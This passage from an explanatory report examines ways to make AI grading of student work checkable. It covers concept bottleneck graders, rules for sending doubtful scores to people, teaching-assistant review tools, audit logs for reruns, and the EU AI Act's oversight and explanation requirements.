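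There is little experimental support for this method, since Palod and colleagues' comparison of arguments on both sides with no explanation was inconclusive. The method can also cast doubt on a correct grade, because a model can usually produce some objection to a good answer. The arguments are new text, so they don't show how the grader reached its score. If the model misreads the same passage again, both arguments may repeat the mistake.

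### Building the grade out of the criterion scores

Instead of testing whether the reasons led to the grade, a developer can build a grader in which they must. EssayCBM and AnalyticScore both take this approach. In a concept bottleneck model, the type to which EssayCBM belongs, the grade depends only on the scores for the criteria, or concepts:

$$\hat y = \psi(\varphi(x))$$

Here x is the student's work together with the question, φ produces the criterion scores, and ψ turns them into a grade. Since ψ never receives the essay, the essay can affect the grade only through the criterion scores.

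*REC-CBM* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a version for open-ended answers. A small language model converts the text into numbers. For each criterion, a separate component gives more weight to the relevant words and estimates a level. Another step adjusts these estimates to account for errors in the human and AI labels used in training. A weighted sum of the adjusted estimates then gives each possible grade a value, and the system assigns the grade with the highest value.

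The adjustment makes the result a little less tidy than an instructor might expect. It multiplies the list of criterion scores, s, by a table of weights, A, that the model learned in training:

$$\mu = A\,s$$

Suppose two criteria, evidence and organisation, have scores of 0.5 and 1.0 on a scale from 0 to 1, and A gives each score a weight of 0.8 in its own adjusted value and 0.1 in the other's. The adjusted score for evidence is then 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.5, and for organisation it is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 1.0 = 0.85. If the instructor lowers the organisation score to 0, the adjusted evidence score falls to 0.4. One criterion can therefore affect another by design, much as in the halo effect, although here the weights can be inspected.

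This design does not always reduce accuracy. REC-CBM built on RoBERTa, a small language model, correctly graded 74.6% of short answers, 64.2% of essays and 64.2% of reading-comprehension answers. RoBERTa without the bottleneck reached 71.5%, 62.0% and 62.4%. With another small model, T5-Base, the bottleneck lowered accuracy on the short answers from 74.1% to 72.4%.

Zhao and colleagues also replaced some of the predicted criterion scores and recomputed the grade. When they replaced the most criteria, wrong or random scores cut accuracy by 30 to 45 percentage points. This confirms that the grade depends on the criterion scores, as the design guarantees. Correct scores hardly improved the grades. One likely reason is that the researchers replaced the scores the model was most confident about, many of which were presumably right already. Instructors would more often want to correct the doubtful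 ones.

As with AnalyticScore's labels, we can't see how the system arrived at each criterion score. The RoBERTa version assigned the wrong level to about 26% of the criteria for short answers, 36% for essays and 24% for reading comprehension. The system can highlight the words that received the most weight, but the highlights don't explain why those words led to a 1 instead of a 2. If dialect lowers the score for "organisation", the grade will still follow from that score, but it will be unfair. The regrading test is still useful here because a tester can see which criterion score changed.

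The Duolingo English Test, an online exam that universities use for admissions, limits a language model's influence on the score. The test divides writing ability into parts and uses measurements derived from a language model for only one of them, according to Huang and colleagues, who draw on a 2026 report by Madnani, Mulcaire and Cai. Madnani and colleagues object that scoring directly with deep learning "cedes both control and verifiability".

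Restricting a language model's measurement to one part of the score limits how much an error in it can change the grade. Suppose a test is out of 20 points and grammar counts for a quarter of them. If the measurement is used only for the grammar score, an error in it can lower a student's total by at most 5 points and cannot change the content score. Test developers can also calculate how much each part contributed to the total.

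The measurement itself may be just as hard to understand. Duolingo's *Scoring Guide for Teachers, 2026* (2026) explains that the AI analyses many features of the language that serve as "clues to overall language ability", rather than judging writing as a human rater would. A feature that is a good clue for most test takers can be misleading for some. Duolingo reports that the AI agrees with human raters about 85% of the time, roughly as often as two humans agree with each other, but the overall rate doesn't show which test takers those are.

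### Sending doubtful grades to a person

Another option is to let the AI grade the cases it handles well and leave the rest to people. Cvengros and Kortemeyer tested several rules for making that split, none of which relied on the AI's explanations. The exam's 46 parts gave them 13,616 scores to compare with the teaching assistants' marks.

One rule accepts the AI's score only if it awarded at least a certain share of the points. A human marks everything else.

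| AI scores accepted | Share of all scores | Accepted scores that were too low | Accepted scores that were too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 24% | 14% |
| At least half of the points | 47% | 11% | 25% |
| At least 70% of the points | 33% | 4% | 23% |
| Full marks only | 27% | 0% | 20% |

The rule protects students from harsh errors, which are the ones they complain about, but the last row shows 0% only because nobody can deserve more than full marks. One in five of those scores was still too generous. An institution that adopted the rule would leave these generous errors in place, and students don't complain about them.

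The researchers also used a standard formula from test theory to predict how well each student should do on each part:

$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a_j(\theta_i-b_j)}}$$

In this formula, θ is the student's ability, b is the part's difficulty, and a is how sharply the part separates strong students from weak ones. If the predicted score is 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1 and the AI gives 0, the gap of 0.8 makes the grade suspicious. The team accepted the 85% of scores with a gap of 0.5 or less. Total scores then tracked the teaching assistants' totals more closely, but the share of individual scores that matched exactly stayed at 64%.

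Such a rule flags surprising scores, which can still be right. It can also miss a bias that affects all of a student's work. In real use, the estimate of the student's ability would come from the AI's own scores, so if the AI marked the student down on every part, the predicted scores would also fall and the low scores would look normal.

The simplest rule was to have people grade the questions that the AI grades badly. The AI's score matched the teaching assistant's exactly for 80% of the answers to a question that asked for a long written explanation, but for only 33% of the answers to one that required drawing on a graph. Cvengros and Kortemeyer estimated that having the AI mark half of the exam would have cut the cost of grading these students from about $2,250 to $1,225, not counting the time needed to scan the scripts. Only one person marked each part, so some of the AI's apparent errors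 may have been human errors.

### Leaving the score for the instructor to enter

The design of the screen can also make it harder to approve a grade without reviewing it. In *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions*, Lu, Ju and colleagues (2026) built FeedbackWriter, a tool for teaching assistants at the University of Michigan. For every rubric item, the AI highlights relevant sentences in the essay, judges whether the student has met the requirement, and drafts a comment. The teaching assistant can change any of these. The boxes for the score and the final feedback start empty, so a person has to fill them in.

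The researchers tested the tool in an economics course with 354 students and 11 teaching assistants. For the first assignment, the teaching assistants wrote feedback with the tool for a random half of the students and without it for the other half. The groups swapped for the second assignment. All the teaching assistants had the same rubrics and collection of past comments.

Students who received feedback written with the tool produced better revisions, by half a standard deviation, which is roughly enough to move a student from the 50th to the 70th percentile. The two groups did not differ significantly on a test after the revision. Revisions improved more when the teaching assistants had adopted more of the AI's criticisms, but the trial did not randomise how many they adopted, so other differences between the essays or the teaching assistants could explain this.

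The trial is good evidence that the tool improves feedback, but it did not measure whether teaching assistants catch wrong judgments. According to Michigan Engineering's *AI helps instructors give better feedback but can't replace them*, the assistants agreed with 88% of the AI's judgments on rubric items and corrected 12%. Without an independent set of correct judgments, we can't tell whether the 88% includes mistakes they missed. If every correction was justified but the assistants noticed only half of the errors, the AI was wrong on 24% of items.

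Leaving the score box empty is also a weaker check than having teaching assistants mark before they see the AI's output, because they have already seen a coloured signal that the requirement is met or missing. In a preparatory study, Lu and colleagues had five teaching assistants write their own feedback before seeing the AI's comments. That order takes longer, but an instructor could use it for a sample of essays and the ordinary screen for the rest.

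### Records that allow a second run

Most of these checks require a record of the rubric, the prompt and the name of the model. *OASIS* (Shakur, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes a grading platform that UT Southwestern Medical Center in Dallas has used since 2023, mainly for exams in which medical students examine simulated patients. The platform has processed more than 7,000 recordings and written documents.

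For each run, the platform stores the version of the rubric, the prompts, the model's name, its raw output, the final scores with their evidence and rationales, and what the human reviewer did. It also stores instructions for running the same grading again. To identify a piece of grading, it uses a hash, a short code that software computes from a file and that changes if anyone alters a single character:

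$$k_{\text{input}} = H(\text{rubric},\ \text{student's work},\ \text{item}), \qquad k_{\text{output}} = H(k_{\text{input}},\ \text{model},\ \text{supplier})$$

Two scores that share the first code came from the same work, rubric and item. An auditor can then compare two models on identical material, or confirm that only the intended detail changed in a regrading test.

A replay may still give a different score. Shakur and colleagues warn that a supplier can change a hosted model without changing its name. A downloaded model is easier to preserve, but its output also depends on the software and settings used to run it. One different score isn't a sign of tampering, so an auditor should run the grading several times. Like QualAnalyzer's records, the log can't establish which part of the text produced the score, but auditors can use it to run experiments that could.

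The status "accepted" doesn't necessarily mean that anyone compared the score with the student's work. Every score starts as "pending" and becomes "accepted" or, if a person overrides it, "reviewed". Reviewers can accept many scores at once. Shakur and colleagues estimate that the platform reduces manual grading effort by 95–97%, and attribute this to bulk acceptance combined with selective corrections. An institution can check accepted scores by having someone mark a random sample of those items without seeing the scores.

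### What EU law will require

Annex III of the EU's AI Act lists AI systems intended to evaluate learning outcomes as high-risk, so most AI graders used by schools and universities in the EU will probably fall under the rules for high-risk systems. Article 14 requires suppliers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, override it, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions. Article 26 requires the institution to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

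Article 86 lets a person subject to a decision based on a high-risk system's output ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies when the decision has legal effects or similarly significant effects on the person, and the person believes that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. It could plausibly cover a failed final exam, but probably not a lost point on a weekly quiz.

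Institutions have more time to prepare because an amending regulation postponed the high-risk rules, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules*. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the systems in Annex III. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, names education among the fields covered.

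Displayed reasoning could help meet the oversight duty. A comment that points to a passage helps an instructor interpret a score and override a wrong one. But a product that relied on comments alone would have trouble with automation bias, which written reasons can increase. Instructors would have a much better idea of when not to trust the grader if they also had error rates for each type of question and results from regrading tests, and routinely marked some work before seeing the AI's grade.

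The duty to explain a decision covers the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. To describe the AI's role, the institution needs a record of what happened, but not a chain of thought. The record might show, for example, that the AI suggested 2/4 and an instructor marked the answer again and gave 3/4. An instructor who has applied the rubric can explain the main elements of the decision by giving their own reasons. But if the instructor approved the 2/4 without reading the answer, the institution has only the AI's comment to pass on, and it can't confidently tell the student that the comment gives the real reason they lost the points.
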